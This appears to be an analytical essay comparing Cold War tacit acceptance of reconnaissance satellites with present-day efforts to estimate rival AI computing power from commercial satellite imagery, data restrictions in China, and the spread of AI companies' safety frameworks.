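Soviet public opposition to reconnaissance satellites seems to have softened in the winter of 1963 to 1964, later than Sislin and Caddell suggest. They write that by 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both had photographic satellites, both knew it, and neither significantly protested. The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, which evidently dates from 1962, records that a ban on such satellites had come up around United Nations talks in Geneva. Sislin and Caddell also report that the Soviet ambassador to the UN sought a ban in September 1963. *Surveillance from Space*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine on 1 October 1963, reported that the Soviets were still complaining "bitterly" of espionage. But the declaration on space law that the UN General Assembly adopted that December contained no ban, and in January 1964 U. Alexis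 Johnson, a senior State Department official, described the Soviet attitude as a mixture of muted complaint and reluctant acceptance.

In private Khrushchev had accepted the satellites much earlier, to judge by the remarks that Sislin and Caddell collect from American documents.

| Year | Soviet position in public | Khrushchev in private |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Denounces the U-2 flight; does not protest against Corona | Tells the Paris summit that American satellites may take as many pictures as they want |
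| 1962 | A ban comes up around UN talks | Tells the American ambassador that he has seen Soviet satellite photographs of airfields and factories |
| 1963 | Seeks a UN ban on gathering intelligence by satellite | Tells a Belgian statesman he assumes each country is photographing the other |
| 1964 | Complains less | Tells an American journalist he would be delighted to exchange photographs with President Johnson |

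Thomas Hughes, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, suggested in 1964 that Moscow might want satellites to become legitimate as much as Washington did, while holding back public recognition to use in bargaining.

Gerald Steinberg's *Satellite Reconnaissance* (1983) rightly treats the episode as informal bargaining. The United States kept launching satellites, said as little as possible about them, and promoted the peaceful uses of space. The Soviet Union launched its own, complained at the UN, where it risked little by doing so, and attacked no satellites. Neither made the other a formal offer, but each could see how the other behaved, and American officials closely studied Khrushchev's offhand remarks.

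In *The Long Peace*, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the outcome a "reconnaissance satellite regime" and thought it important to stable relations between the superpowers. In the study of international relations, a regime is a set of shared expectations and rules about conduct in one field, and it can exist before anyone writes the rules down. Steinberg's term describes how the two sides arrived at this regime. Muszyński-Sulima, who had access to documents released after Gaddis wrote, also describes a silently agreed system of mutual surveillance.

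The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did not mention reconnaissance, but it gave this system some legal support by barring states from claiming sovereignty over outer space. This made it hard to treat a satellite like a trespassing aircraft. The Kennedy administration had earlier wanted rules that would protect the military satellites it found useful and keep out weapons it wanted neither side to have. In 1963 it arranged an agreement to keep such weapons out of orbit, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*.

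### Why Moscow stopped objecting

The Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites to protect, and a general ban would have deprived it of their pictures. Borowitz (2021), in *An Interoperable Information Umbrella*, dates the first of them to 1961, though the usual date is 1962. This interest can't fully explain why the Soviet government came to accept American satellites, because its ambassador asked for a ban in September 1963, when Soviet satellites were already flying. If Hughes was right that Moscow was holding out for a better bargain, the request was partly for show. If the request was sincere, owning satellites was not enough to make the Soviet government accept American ones.

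The Soviet Union was also unable to stop the American satellites. Sislin and Caddell write that it could not at first track them. A government that protests loudly about something it cannot prevent draws attention to its own weakness. The Soviet Union had likewise put up with the U-2 while the aircraft flew out of reach, and shot one down when it could. But inability explains Soviet restraint in the early 1960s better than in the 1970s. In October 1970 the Soviet Union carried out a series of anti-satellite tests, and nineteen months later it promised not to interfere with American satellites. By then it was at least partly choosing not to, because an attack would have put its own satellites at risk and perhaps started a war.

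American secrecy made it easier for Soviet leaders to say nothing about the satellites. An intelligence estimate of August 1960 concluded that the Soviet Union would have to react if the United States acknowledged the programme. The Kennedy administration later classified details of every military space programme so that the reconnaissance satellites would not stand out, on the principle that "at night all cats are grey". Richard Leghorn, whose company built Corona's camera, had argued in 1959 that secrecy put the satellites in the worst possible light by making them look like espionage. Washington did not try openness while Soviet tolerance was still fragile, so nobody can say whether it would have worked. But secrecy was probably not the reason Soviet leaders kept quiet, because it had also surrounded the U-2 and did not protect it once a missile could reach it.

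Khrushchev may also have thought he had little to lose. He told the American ambassador in 1962 that satellite photographs showed planes on an airfield but not what the planes were for, and that essential information could always be concealed.

The most plausible account combines these motives. Moscow first let the satellites pass because it could not stop them, and continued to do so once it had satellites of its own that it wanted to keep. Because the United States stayed silent, Moscow never had to explain this to anyone.

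### A clause for systems that neither side would describe

Talks on limiting strategic weapons began in Helsinki in November 1969. Neither side expected on-site inspections, so each would have to check on the other with its own equipment. The American government had to persuade Congress that it could detect cheating, but the satellites that would do most of the detecting were officially secret.

In May 1969, Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, had proposed an openly declared satellite built only for verification, so that neither government would have to disclose its existing satellites. The administration did not adopt the proposal. Instead, the negotiators used a euphemism, "national technical means of verification". The term also covered ground stations and aircraft, but The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* identifies satellites as the main source of intelligence for checking a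 treaty.

By the end of 1970 the two delegations had an implied understanding that neither side would interfere with the other's means or adopt new forms of deliberate concealment. They wrote this into Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which they signed in May 1972 and which limited defences against missiles. The article has three parts:

1. Each party will use the national technical means at its disposal, in a manner consistent with generally recognised principles of international law.
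2. Neither party will interfere with the other's means when the other is using them in that manner.
3. Neither party will deliberately conceal things in ways that impede verification, though neither has to change its current construction or overhaul practices.

The article protects equipment according to its purpose, without naming specific types, so each side could rely on it without admitting that it owned a spy satellite. The reference to international law in effect excluded spy planes, since states have sovereignty over their airspace. It also let the parties avoid saying whether photographing a country from orbit was legal.

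This last ambiguity worried the Americans. They had planned to read a statement into the record that the article would not require either side to change how it currently operated its equipment, and the Soviet delegation had agreed to stay silent. On 2 February 1972 the delegation changed its mind. It would now answer any such statement by saying that the article was adequate and needed no interpretation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree that current practices were legal, and the office of the secretary of defense wanted a formal statement to that effect. The State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency preferred to say nothing. Major Harold Coyle followed the talks for the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency that managed the satellites. He recorded speculation that, without a statement, Moscow might later challenge the satellites. But if the Americans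 asked Moscow to confirm in words what it had accepted in practice, they could also get an answer that was worse than silence.

The article put the rule in writing but did not define interference or deliberate concealment, and American officials had to consider whether further development of Soviet anti-satellite weapons counted as interference.

The satellites also made some limits on weapons harder to write. The Americans had considered banning tests of missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. These missiles release several objects in space, as American reconnaissance satellites did when they dropped their film. A new satellite model, HEXAGON, would carry four film capsules. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office examined the objects' weight, drag and propulsion, and when and where they separated, but found nothing that would reliably distinguish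 a film capsule from a warhead. One of his officers warned that if a change in the number of capsules was grounds for a challenge, Moscow would challenge the first HEXAGON launch. The negotiators put off the question of multiple warheads.

President Jimmy Carter publicly acknowledged in October 1978 that the United States photographed other countries from space. According to the CIA's *Unsolicited Proposal to Assess*, he was preparing for a Senate fight over the next arms treaty, SALT II, and expected to have to show that its terms were verifiable. He still did not disclose the National Reconnaissance Office, which stayed secret until 1992. The United States and the Soviet Union had put a rule in writing six years before the American government admitted what the rule was about. They did not have to be open about the satellites to reach a formal agreement, and negotiators might have found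 it harder to agree if openness had been required.

### Whether watching kept the peace

Carter said that photographic satellites helped to stabilise world affairs. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, tested this idea with data on pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. They found that a pair was less likely to have a militarised dispute with high casualties if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest when both had them. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they add that the protection for states with satellites remains after allowing for differences in power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

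Early and Gartzke base their explanation on the fact that a satellite works almost as well when everyone knows about it, whereas a human spy is useless once identified. An attacker that knows it is being watched can't count on surprise. The defender then has less fear of a surprise attack and so less reason to strike first. Satellites would help an attacker too, but Early and Gartzke argue that when both sides can see that one has an advantage, the weaker side usually makes concessions, avoiding a war.

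The finding is evidence for Carter's view, but the effect of satellites is hard to separate from that of nuclear deterrence. By Borowitz's list, only eight states had launched a reconnaissance satellite by 2010. Six of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel, France and India) also had nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, almost certainly did. The other two, Japan and Germany, were under American protection. Statistical controls can do only so much with such a small and unusual group. The study also measures whether states owned satellites, not whether their rivals tolerated them, so it cannot show that the unwritten norm itself prevented any wars.

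Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote for Good Authority that satellites had deprived Moscow of surprise and that Putin might hesitate to attack without it. Russia then invaded even though other countries had watched it mass its troops, a clear case in which observation did not prevent a large attack. A single war doesn't overturn an average over sixty years, and Early and Gartzke had warned that satellites cannot reveal why a state is doing something.

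### Why the test moratorium collapsed

The moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 was also unwritten, but it was public. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same while the three negotiated a treaty. The moratorium took firm hold seven months later, after many hurried tests. It lasted nearly three years and survived a change of American president. The Soviet Union ended it by resuming tests in September 1961.

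McDonnell attributes the difficulties of the treaty talks to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and competition between the two sides for public support. The satellite arrangement was less exposed to all three.

The moratorium required each side to stop improving its weapons, and each had weapons designers and officers who wanted to resume that work. Tolerating satellites required much less of the Soviet Union. It had to refrain from attacking American satellites, which for years it lacked the means to do, and in return its own satellites flew undisturbed. In terms of the repeated game, the temptation to break the norm was therefore weaker.

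Breaches also differed in how easily the other side would notice them. An explosion in the atmosphere was easy to detect, but an underground test could pass for an earthquake, so each government had to wonder whether the other was cheating. If a satellite suddenly stopped working over enemy territory, its owner might suspect an accident but would at least know that something had happened. Destroying a satellite would also have been a new and openly hostile act, whereas resuming tests meant going back to what both countries had done for years.

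Publicity seems to have hurt the moratorium more than it helped. It made any breach visible, which should have discouraged one, but it also gave each side an audience to impress at the other's expense and led critics at home to ask why the country was holding back. A president was unlikely to face public pressure to end the satellite arrangement, because his government would not admit it existed.

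The treaty of August 1963 made part of the moratorium binding. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other from outside. American Vela satellites monitored for the flash of an explosion, and The Space Review describes them as in effect the first satellites used to verify a treaty.

### When rivals tolerate being watched

These cases suggest three conditions. They are better treated as hypotheses than as laws, because the cases all come from a single rivalry and several relevant circumstances changed at the same time.

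Each side has to gain from surveillance to accept it. Open Skies would have mainly helped the United States, and the Soviet Union rejected it within two weeks. Moscow accepted satellite surveillance in a treaty only after it had been running its own satellites for about a decade. McDonnell reaches a similar conclusion from three case studies of nuclear diplomacy, finding that cooperation was more likely to last when neither side expected it to give one of them a relative advantage.

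Watching also has to be hard to stop. If the Soviet Union had been able to bring down satellites in 1960 as easily as it brought down Powers, it might well have done so before it had any reason to value the practice. The technology gave both governments time to get used to it. (Commercial photographs of data centres are hard to prevent for much the same reason.)

The evidence is weakest for the condition that what the watcher sees must not enable a disarming attack, one that destroys the other side's weapons before it can use them. Corona revealed the location of Soviet missile sites when the Soviet Union had few missiles. In 1964 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had at most 220 heavy bombers and 197 missiles that could reach the United States, which had more than 1,100 long-range bombers and 800 intercontinental missiles. If this condition were strictly necessary, Moscow should have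 tried harder to stop the satellites in those years. Other Soviet behavior is consistent with the condition but does not prove it. Moscow objected more in the early 1960s than later, and it signed Article XII only when it had a far larger force, partly on submarines that a camera in orbit could not find at sea.

The same photographs that made an enemy's missiles easier to target could also make an attack less tempting, by removing the fear that would have motivated it. In the 1950s some American officers, including the bomber commander Curtis LeMay, wanted the government to consider striking first, before the Soviet Union pulled ahead. Muszyński-Sulima argues that Corona ended serious talk of this kind by showing that the Soviet Union was well behind.

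Late in the Cold War, the United States put satellites to more direct military use. The Elliott School of International Affairs' *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024) summarises research by the historian Aaron Bateman, who used newly declassified documents to show that satellites were part of an American effort to gain an edge over the Soviet Union through advanced technology. This effort encouraged the development of anti-satellite weapons and led to an arms competition in space. The ban on interference was by then in a signed treaty, but neither side could rely on it as much once the satellites it protected could also help to win a war.

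## Counting a rival's computing power from open sources

During the Cold War, governments owned the reconnaissance satellites and kept the pictures secret. Private buyers can now get a detailed satellite photograph of almost any data centre for a few hundred to several thousand dollars. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, buys these pictures and publishes estimates of how much computing power the buildings hold. If rival developers or governments ever converged on an unwritten limit on computing power, estimates like these would be one of the few ways they could check on each other.

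### From cleared land to a chip count

The first step in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is to find the data centre. Company announcements and news reports reveal most of the big ones, and others turn up by accident. Researchers looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park came across new sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. When a report names only a county, researchers search satellite pictures for freshly cleared land and compare the buildings with data centres they already know. From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, except that it has cooling units with fans on the roof or along the walls, rows of backup generators, and usually an electrical substation nearby.

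The researchers then look for paperwork. In the United States a data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application shows how many there are and how much power each can supply. Companies often install enough backup to run the whole site, so the total suggests how much power the site uses, though the largest new sites increasingly have less than full backup. Some applications also contain blueprints and the owner's name.

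The most important step is counting the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the cooling has to be roughly in proportion to the power that the chips draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. Two formulas then lead from cooling to chips:

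IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI expresses the result in H100-equivalents, which is the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would match the site's peak performance.

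Commercial photographs of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, show three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, one with far fewer cooling towers than the others. AI servers tend to need more than ten times as much power for their size as ordinary ones, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, concluded that this zone probably held no powerful AI chips and left it out. In the other zones, they found four buildings that looked complete, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

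They also had to work out whether the buildings were running. One picture showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, which appear when the blades move as the satellite takes the picture. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation.

The figure of 286 megawatts assumes that the buildings are full. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, about 76 percent of server racks in the district are reportedly occupied, which lowers the estimate to 216 megawatts for the four buildings and 170 for the three that are running.

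Satellites cannot photograph the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their number from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after it is sold. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which works out to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for other equipment. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an H100. The 910Cs therefore equal about 80,000 H100s, and the older chips bring the total to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

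Repeating the exercise for each building gives a timeline of the whole site:

| Building entering service | Date | IT power of the site | Compute of the site (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| Building 4 | May 2026 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| Building 5 | August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| Building 2 | December 2026 (projected) | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| Building 6 | February 2028 (projected) | 351 MW | 141,000 |

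### How accurate the estimates are

The upper end of the Horinger range is almost four times the lower end, partly because of uncertainty in the cooling model. A cooling unit's true capacity could be half or double what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice the errors seem to be smaller. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

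Few sites allow such a direct check. Where Epoch AI had some other reference value, such as a known number of chips, the model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of that value. But Epoch AI had used these values to tune the model, so the agreement overstates the model's accuracy. Overall, Epoch AI judges that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time.

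An analyst who misidentifies the equipment can make much larger errors. Epoch AI once put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Comparing several sources helps catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

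The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite pictures with official statements at two sites. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so the comparison is not a fully independent test of the method. One site was a data centre that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The pictures confirmed Khazna's October 2024 announcement that it had broken ground. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and part of the building still had no visible steel in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

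The other site was Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's estimates of its power ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. Estimates this uncertain can distinguish a very large site from a medium-sized one, but they are not precise enough to settle a dispute over whether a company exceeded a limit by a fifth.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites in November 2025. They had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, around 15 percent of the roughly 15 million that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, with a confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent because the world total is itself an estimate. Most of the sites are still in the United States.

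### What nobody can count from outside

Counting a data centre's cooling fans doesn't show what the chips are doing. Outsiders often don't know who is using them either, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from other companies on secret terms. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a new data centre may show only that more people are using chatbots.

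Sites below about 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and two 90-megawatt sites would together slightly exceed Horinger's present power. A company may still be able to train a large model on chips spread across several sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models across several campuses. Some large buildings are also hard to assess from outside. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious external fans.

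Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents can mislead because it compares chips by peak speed, which matters most for training. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but runs finished models about as well on some tasks because it can move data in and out of memory quickly. The measure would therefore understate what a country with many H20s could do with models it already had.

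Satellite images cannot show improvements in algorithms. A laboratory that halves the computation needed for a given result gains as much as one that doubles its stock of chips, but nothing outside its building changes.

These gaps determine which unwritten limits rivals could monitor. Among the large American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from one year to 3.6 years. A rival would therefore have months or years of warning that someone was breaking a limit on building very large data centres, before the cheat gained much from it. A breach of a limit on how developers use chips they already own might never become visible. Thermal images, such as those from the HotSat-2 satellite launched in March 2026, may help to show how heavily a site is being used, but not what it is being used for.

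### What the Horinger estimate tells Washington and Beijing

Cottier and Bye compared Horinger with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts it at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of IT power as of August 2026. Horinger has about 7 percent of that compute. If the Colossus 2 figure is exact, the uncertainty about Horinger gives a range of 3 to 13 percent.

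The most useful finding for the American government may be that electricity is not holding Huawei back. China has plenty of it, though Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.85 for Colossus 2. Huawei also sells too few chips to make up the difference. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that it had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, all of them would supply less than two thirds of the compute of Colossus 2. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, as the main constraint. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

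Comparing two sites can exaggerate the gap between two countries. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the United States had about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance in early 2025 and China about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one rather than fourteen to one. The two estimates use different dates and methods, and both cover only part of the world's compute. China also has many Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled, that Huawei's sales don't include.

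American officials could use the estimate to argue for opposite policies. It can support keeping export controls because they appear to work, or slowing down because the lead is comfortable. (Models of AI races also disagree about whether a visible gap calms the side that is behind.)

The Chinese government presumably already knew what was at Horinger, but it learns how much foreigners can work out and which shortage American officials would most want to prolong. It also gets a dated, building-by-building account of the American data centres, which Epoch AI can describe in more detail than most Chinese ones because American permits and company filings are public. China therefore benefits from American openness without having to offer as much in return, much as the Soviet Union did when it rejected Open Skies in 1955.

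### Tolerance or inability

A state that lets outsiders count its chips is showing tolerance only if it could stop them, and states can do little to stop satellites from photographing their territory. *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1999, explains that a country has no grounds in international law to object to being photographed from space. The Soviet bloc and many developing countries had wanted a right to review pictures of their territory and perhaps withhold them, but the principles the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986 gave them only the right to buy copies at a reasonable price.

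The United States kept some control over its own satellite companies. Its licences let the government limit what a commercial operator collected or sold when national security or foreign policy was at stake, a power known as shutter control. The government also barred American companies from selling pictures of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources, and the president could extend the ban to other regions. In principle, Washington could use such powers to stop American operators from selling pictures of American data centres. But Epoch AI also buys pictures from Airbus, a European company, and uses free ones from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Its list of the method's limitations includes missing permits, hidden cooling equipment and secret leases, but not government restrictions on pictures. China had no comparable legal power to stop the American operator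 Vantor from photographing Horinger on 18 August 2026.

Companies don't have to announce how many chips they own, but some disclose figures about their computing power anyway. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. SpaceX gave exact figures for Colossus 2 in its S-1 filing, which companies submit to American regulators before selling shares to the public. The filing listed the first group of chips at about 210 megawatts. A photograph from September 2025 had shown 121 chillers, which Epoch AI estimates could cool about 200 megawatts.

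This is a good match, but later figures for Colossus 2 are less independent of the company. The filing implies about 830 megawatts for the AI servers installed by June 2026. Epoch AI's published estimate is 946 megawatts, which equals that figure multiplied by 1.14, its usual allowance for other computing equipment. The cooling equipment alone suggested about 850 megawatts.

Outsiders have also corrected a company's public claim. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's pictures showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. By June the site was close to one gigawatt.

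These disclosures seem to reflect self-interest more than a norm among developers. Investors and customers want to know that a company has enough chips, and a company preparing to sell shares has to tell them. Pilz and colleagues find that Nvidia and AMD, which sell to many customers, gain from publicising large installations, while Google, which mostly keeps its chips for itself, says little about where they are. They also suggest that some companies prefer to leave rivals unsure of their position.

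These cases give no evidence that developers accept being counted because their competitors do, or that they would start hiding equipment if their competitors did. The best evidence for a norm would be a company that could conceal a site cheaply and chose not to. Amazon's buildings show that a large data centre can work without visible fans, but Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Companies therefore seem to tolerate the pictures mostly because they cannot hide what the pictures show.

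Governments cannot stop satellites from photographing a site, but they can withhold documents, so leaving documents public comes closer to tolerating foreign scrutiny. American authorities still publish permits. In September 2026 a local government in China announced that a building at Horinger had passed a completion step, and Epoch AI used the announcement to predict when the building would open. Whoever published it may not have considered how a foreign analyst would use it.

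### China closes its databases

Chinese authorities closed several such sources in 2022 and 2023. The restrictions began before the episode usually blamed for them. At the end of 2022, Wind, China's leading provider of financial data, told customers it would limit foreign access to some business and economic information. According to IAPP's *Leading Chinese financial data provider restricts offshore access*, this followed a request from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, whose new data rules had taken effect on 1 September.

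In March 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, warned foreign institutions that it would restrict their access. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* attributes this to a reported directive from the security services. From April, Qichacha, a database of Chinese companies, asked users for a Chinese phone number. By early May, Bloomberg News' *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023) had reported that Wind had closed its corporate registry to clients outside mainland China, although its other services continued as normal.

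That month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the campaign against foreign access "began in earnest" after studies based on public information alarmed senior Chinese officials (quoted in Schneider and Zhang, 2023). One of these, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined how the Chinese military hoped to obtain American-designed chips. *China Tightens Its Grip on Data and Narrative* (Adams, 2023) says the restrictions applied to foreign think tanks, research firms and other users outside finance.

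The think tank reports probably accelerated a policy already under way. Wind's first restrictions came from general data rules, months before the campaign became news. Around the same time, the authorities targeted the Chinese offices of several foreign consultancies and passed a broader counter-espionage law, which suggests a wider concern about foreigners collecting information. The *Journal*'s account of what alarmed the officials is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it against Chinese government records.

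In an essay for Time, CSET researchers listed contracts, patents, conference proceedings, dissertations and statistics among the material that foreigners could no longer access. Contracts matter most for counting chips, because a purchase record can show what a buyer ordered and from whom. American government bodies also lost sources. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) notes that a congressional commission had cited Qichacha in reports on China's space capabilities and on China's system for rating companies. Readers abroad could no longer easily check those citations.

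Some of the information remained available to those who could pay. In October 2023, Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) reported that Datenna, a Dutch intelligence company, had opened an American subsidiary to serve government clients. The American government could therefore still learn a good deal about Chinese companies, but the public and smaller research groups learned less. A private report to one government also cannot create common knowledge between that government and another.

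The CSET researchers argued that China had harmed itself, because analysts without good data tend to assume the worst. They had an obvious interest in regaining access, but their argument fits Iraq in the 1990s, which made an abandoned weapons programme look active by obstructing inspectors. *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) makes a similar case. It was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank whose work had reportedly angered Beijing.

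### China leaves the supercomputer list

The TOP500 is a public ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, to which owners submit their machines voluntarily. According to Pilz and colleagues, announcements of new Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s frequently led to American sanctions. The US government restricted exports to the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centres because it was concerned about military uses. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines, and newer, faster ones from elsewhere have gradually displaced the Chinese machines already on the list.

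Pilz and colleagues think the sanctions probably caused the growing secrecy. The timing supports this, and an owner had a clear reason to keep quiet if publicity could lead to it losing access to American parts. Unlike the CNKI restrictions, this decision removed information that nobody had been obliged to provide.

The loss removed a specific way to count a machine's chips. Many entries on the list gave the type of processor and the total number of cores. Dividing that total by the number of cores in each chip gave the number of chips, a far more direct method than counting fans on a roof.

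Yet outsiders lost less knowledge than the loss of the list suggests, because Chinese-speaking analysts found other sources. Fewer Chinese systems entered the dataset of Pilz and colleagues in 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024. The dataset's Chinese systems accounted for 14 percent of China's computing performance in 2020, 10 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024, based on a market research firm's estimate of the national total.

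### How export controls can destroy the evidence behind them

Estimates of Chinese compute help American officials enforce export controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs better information to know how China uses its compute, and calls for something like the identity checks that banks run on customers. But once officials act on a published estimate, disclosure becomes riskier for the next company. A firm that expects sanctions if it reveals its chips will stop announcing them, and a local government that learns its notices help foreign regulators may stop posting them.

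The sources that analysts need to interpret photographs of a data center are also the most likely to disappear. For the Horinger site, Cottier and Bye knew from Huawei's documents what kind of servers it used and roughly how its chips performed, and Epoch AI had a reported occupancy rate. An analyst who had only the photographs, assumed that every rack was full, and guessed that the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would estimate that the site's three buildings held about 260,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. Such an overestimate would support the worst-case thinking that the CSET researchers feared.

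Enforcement at home could also lead American companies to hide their equipment. In 2025 aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, where xAI had been offered permits for 15. After public complaints xAI removed the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists presents this as a success and recommends that state governments use such pictures to check whether developers follow the law. The removal benefited people who live near the site, but the case also gives the next developer a reason to put its equipment under a roof.

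Officials cannot reasonably ignore what they learn just to keep a source open, and smugglers would hide some chips regardless of what analysts publish. During the Cold War, the American government kept quiet about what it saw. Researchers who publish their estimates cannot do that, but they can conceal how they obtained them. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese supercomputers, and details that would identify the machines, because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had been censored or replaced with malware. Withholding this information protects their sources but makes their figures harder for Chinese officials to check, and rivals are unlikely to coordinate around figures that only one side trusts.

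## Safety frameworks that depend on what competitors do

Several of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish make the company's own safeguards depend on what its rivals do, which is unusual in a public pledge. These competitor clauses are the closest thing in AI to a written statement of when a company would stop observing an unwritten norm.

### How one company's policy spread

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then rules. For example, if a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, or pause development and release if it could not. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework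 on 17 May 2024.

Four days after that, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The signatories included Chinese, South Korean and Emirati companies as well as American ones. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a risk intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

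Three of the twenty companies that eventually signed already had a framework when the summit met. Nine of the other seventeen published one by the end of 2025, bringing METR's count to twelve. GovAI counted thirteen in October 2025 because it included Shanghai AI Lab, which had not signed.

METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks finds similar elements in each. The companies name capabilities that would call for new safeguards, usually assisting with biological weapons, assisting with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. They describe tests meant to show the most a model can do, and say when they will run them. They promise to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model) and to limit misuse after release. They set conditions for halting release or development, assign someone to oversee the policy, and expect to revise it.

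Imitation probably explains the earliest of these documents. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months, though Google DeepMind took eight. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, also write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes one way such copying happens. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A rival that adopts a safety policy to compete for staff may not care whether Anthropic keeps its own, so long as recruits keep asking for one.

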